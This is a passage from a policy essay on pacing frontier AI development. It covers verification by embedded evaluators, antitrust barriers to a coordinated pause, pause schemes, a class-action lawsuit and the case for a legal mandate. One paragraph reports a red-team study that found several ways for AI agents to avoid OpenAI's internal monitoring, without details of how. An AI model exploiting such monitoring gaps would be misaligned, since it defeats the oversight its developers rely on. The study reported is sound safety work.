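| July staff statement | Individual employees | Nothing | There is nothing to breach | Does not apply | Nothing |
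| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, with a promise from OpenAI | Secrecy, but not speed | Evaluators, and the public if a company ends their access | Quickly, if evaluators may speak | Reputation |
| Six-week delay | Anthropic | The start of one training run | Evaluators | No rival has agreed to respond | Better security, reputation |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | One use of new models | Evaluators with access to internal records | No rival has agreed to respond | Practice, reputation |
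| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | No agreed level of risk or speed | Outside testers, in some cases | No procedure or deadline | Nothing specific |

*Own assessment.*

The last column is the weakest. Amodei's answer would be what he calls the Race to the Top, in which good practices attract recruits and customers until other companies copy them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. This works like a small forfeitable contract, because a company that drops the practice loses the recruits. But it can reward only practices that recruits can see. An engineer can find out whether evaluators have badges and desks at a company, but not whether the company used a new model for research on day 9 of a 14-day wait.

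Evaluators could find that out if the company's records are complete, which is far from certain. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal AI agents. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested it for three weeks with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

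The system was meant to catch misbehaving agents, so its gaps don't show that anyone could hide a breach of a pacing agreement. But an evaluator who relies on the same records would miss the same things. METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk report that month and concluded, from examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Rivals who read only published reports would have overestimated the monitoring, which is a good argument for on-site evaluators.

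It is less clear what happens after an evaluator finds a breach. Amodei wants evaluators to verify commitments and report incidents, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators have no such power, so only rivals, customers and employees can punish a breach. In a repeated contest, the threat of retaliation by rivals can be enough to deter a breach, but only if they would learn of it and had been holding back themselves.

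### Why US law treats a pause as a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means judges condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because rival companies would be promising each other to hold back new models. A judge who saw it that way would not consider whether the pause improved safety.

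The rule of reason might not save a pause either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to bad and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and an industry could not defend itself by claiming to be an exception. Developers who say that competition in AI is too dangerous would be making a similar claim.

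Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have bought nothing from the companies. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the proven harm, follow-on class actions, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

That prospect makes an agreement harder to keep as well as to sign. In the two-firm Tullock contest, an agreement to spend almost nothing earns each firm 50 a round and holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.67. If every round under the agreement also brings each firm an expected legal cost of 10, each earns only 40 a round and the critical discount factor rises to 0.77. At an expected cost of 25, the firms earn no more than they would by competing, so the agreement can't hold however patient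 they are (own calculations).

A company can legally slow down on its own, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Anthropic could delay its training run and hope that others follow. Antitrust law therefore pushes developers towards tacit restraint, which can hold in theory but is the form of cooperation that has done worst in experiments. Volunteers in laboratory contests mostly failed to achieve it when they could neither talk nor make promises.

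Felstead points out that making a pause more effective also strengthens the legal case against it. A pause works better if the developers commit to it, notify each other of dangerous results, verify compliance and penalise defection, but all of these are also evidence of an agreement and its terms.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most detailed scheme for pausing. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and the others, once notified, would pause work on similar models. They would investigate and fix the problem, then resume when the model met agreed safety thresholds.

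The scheme reduces a developer's temptation to hide a failed test. Suppose a developer is one month ahead and a failed test means a two-month pause. If it pauses alone, it ends up a month behind. If its rivals pause similar work for the same two months, it keeps its lead and has less to lose by reporting the failure (own calculation).

| Version | What holds it together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
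| Each developer decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a formal agreement | Mutual promises and the threat of retaliation | High, and a court could condemn it outright |
| Each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor | The auditor runs the tests and triggers the pauses | More defensible, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work |
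| The law requires tests and pauses | Government penalties | Mostly disappears |

*The risks follow Felstead's analysis. The second column is partly an own assessment.*

The shared auditor seems the best of the private versions. It would see every developer's results soon after the tests, which keeps the detection lag short, and it could tell the others to pause without revealing how capable the failed model was. Withholding that information would also limit the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in letting close rivals know each other's strength. The auditor would still need a way to deal with a developer that ignored the instruction to pause, and a contract that penalised the developer would make the arrangement more like the formal agreement.

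Congress has allowed some cooperation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) explains that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual harm. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cybersecurity threats, and it might already cover some exchanges between AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models they had already released, possibly because work on unreleased models would attract more attention from regulators.

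Developers can share test methods and warnings with moderate legal risk, but agreeing to act on the warnings is much riskier. In the pacing model, firms' restraint also depends on how soon they learn about unreleased AI models, which labs have the most reason to keep out of joint work.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that customers get less for their money when companies agree to improve their products more slowly than they would under competition. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are seeking triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

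The plaintiffs' complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a government waiver, and Altman had written that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs use Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

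Much of this evidence is thin. The statement "Dario is right" doesn't specify how much slower SpaceXAI will go, or when. Statements this vague are nearly useless as a pacing agreement and are also poor proof of a conspiracy. The plaintiffs have a better point in that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed soon afterwards that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. A great deal depends on whether they were discussing test methods or speed.

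When the press reported the case in September it consisted of a complaint, and no court had ruled on any of it.

Even a weak case can deter developers because they have so many customers. Suppose a jury found that slower progress had made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less. Tripled damages would be $72 a year for each subscriber, or $720 million for every ten million subscribers (own calculation). Proving the $2 loss would be difficult, since the plaintiffs would have to show how good the products would have been without the slowdown.

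### The argument over a waiver

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, with a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversation that would not require officials to take part. The request is modest because a waiver for conversations need not cover an agreement to produce less. AI companies seem to have asked for more elsewhere. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

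The headline indicates that the administration saw the request as an attempt by leading companies to protect their position. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, calls the request "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

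The suspicion is reasonable, because a leader gains from any rule that keeps its rivals behind it. Evidence from research joint ventures also suggests that companies meeting for good reasons sometimes collude. But neither point shows that the danger is invented, and a sincere leader would ask for the same waiver as an insincere one. The terms of the waiver are a better guide than the leader's motives. A waiver that covered test results but not prices, customers or release dates would be of little use to a cartel.

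The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent courts from weighing safety against competition at all, and preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute. A third would instead regulate AI developers directly, arguing that the companies had shown they lack the incentive to keep the technology safe.

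A company can get guidance on a specific plan by asking the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials give their view of it. The department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue new general guidelines on collaboration. They withdrew the previous ones in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room to cooperate than the argument about a waiver implies.

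Guidance mainly restrains the agencies that issue it. It would not have stopped four subscribers from suing, and it does not bind state attorneys general. An exemption passed by Congress could protect companies against agencies, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general. That broader protection makes an exemption more valuable than guidance to honest developers, but also more dangerous if they turn out to be dishonest.

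Either would only remove an obstacle. In the two-firm example, a waiver that eliminated the legal cost would bring the critical discount factor back from 0.77 to 0.67, but no lower.

### What a legal mandate would change

If Congress ordered developers to stop when their models crossed specified thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Asking for such a law is also safer than agreeing in private. The plaintiffs in *Buist* say they do not object to the companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption.

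A mandate would change the incentives too. Unlike a voluntary pact, it could cover companies that refuse to join and companies that don't exist yet. It could also replace retaliation with a penalty, so one firm's breach wouldn't have to send all the others back to racing. In the two-firm contest, a firm that cheats while the other complies gains 50 in that round. If inspectors catch every breach, a fine of more than 50 deters the firm from cheating, however impatient it is. If they catch only half, the fine has to exceed 100, the value of the whole prize (own calculation).

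Fines on that scale may be impossible to collect from a company that has just won a decisive advantage, so the power to stop a project matters more than the power to punish the company afterwards. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both commercial releases and internal training that present an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure. He would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and set the initial waiting period at 60 to 90 days. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with them should not protect companies from liability.

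The AI Futures Project supports much of this but would instead cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland prefers this cap because he expects endless disputes over which models are too dangerous. Inspectors can also measure computing power more easily than danger. But a private agreement to cap computing power would closely resemble a cartel's production quota, so this limit may be the hardest to adopt without a law.

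The US government has already made companies withhold AI models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government intervened with few rules and little transparency. These cases show that companies comply when the government insists, but they involved restricting access to finished models. To stop a training run, officials would need to know about it beforehand.

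An American law would still not bind developers in other countries. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, which limits how long the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, so he wants an early pause followed by a determined attempt to negotiate with China. Amodei seems to expect that good domestic choices can achieve most of that reduction, in which case Congress could do most of what is needed. If Lifland is right, however, a domestic law would mainly give time to negotiate a treaty, and any treaty would face the detection problems that have troubled arms control.
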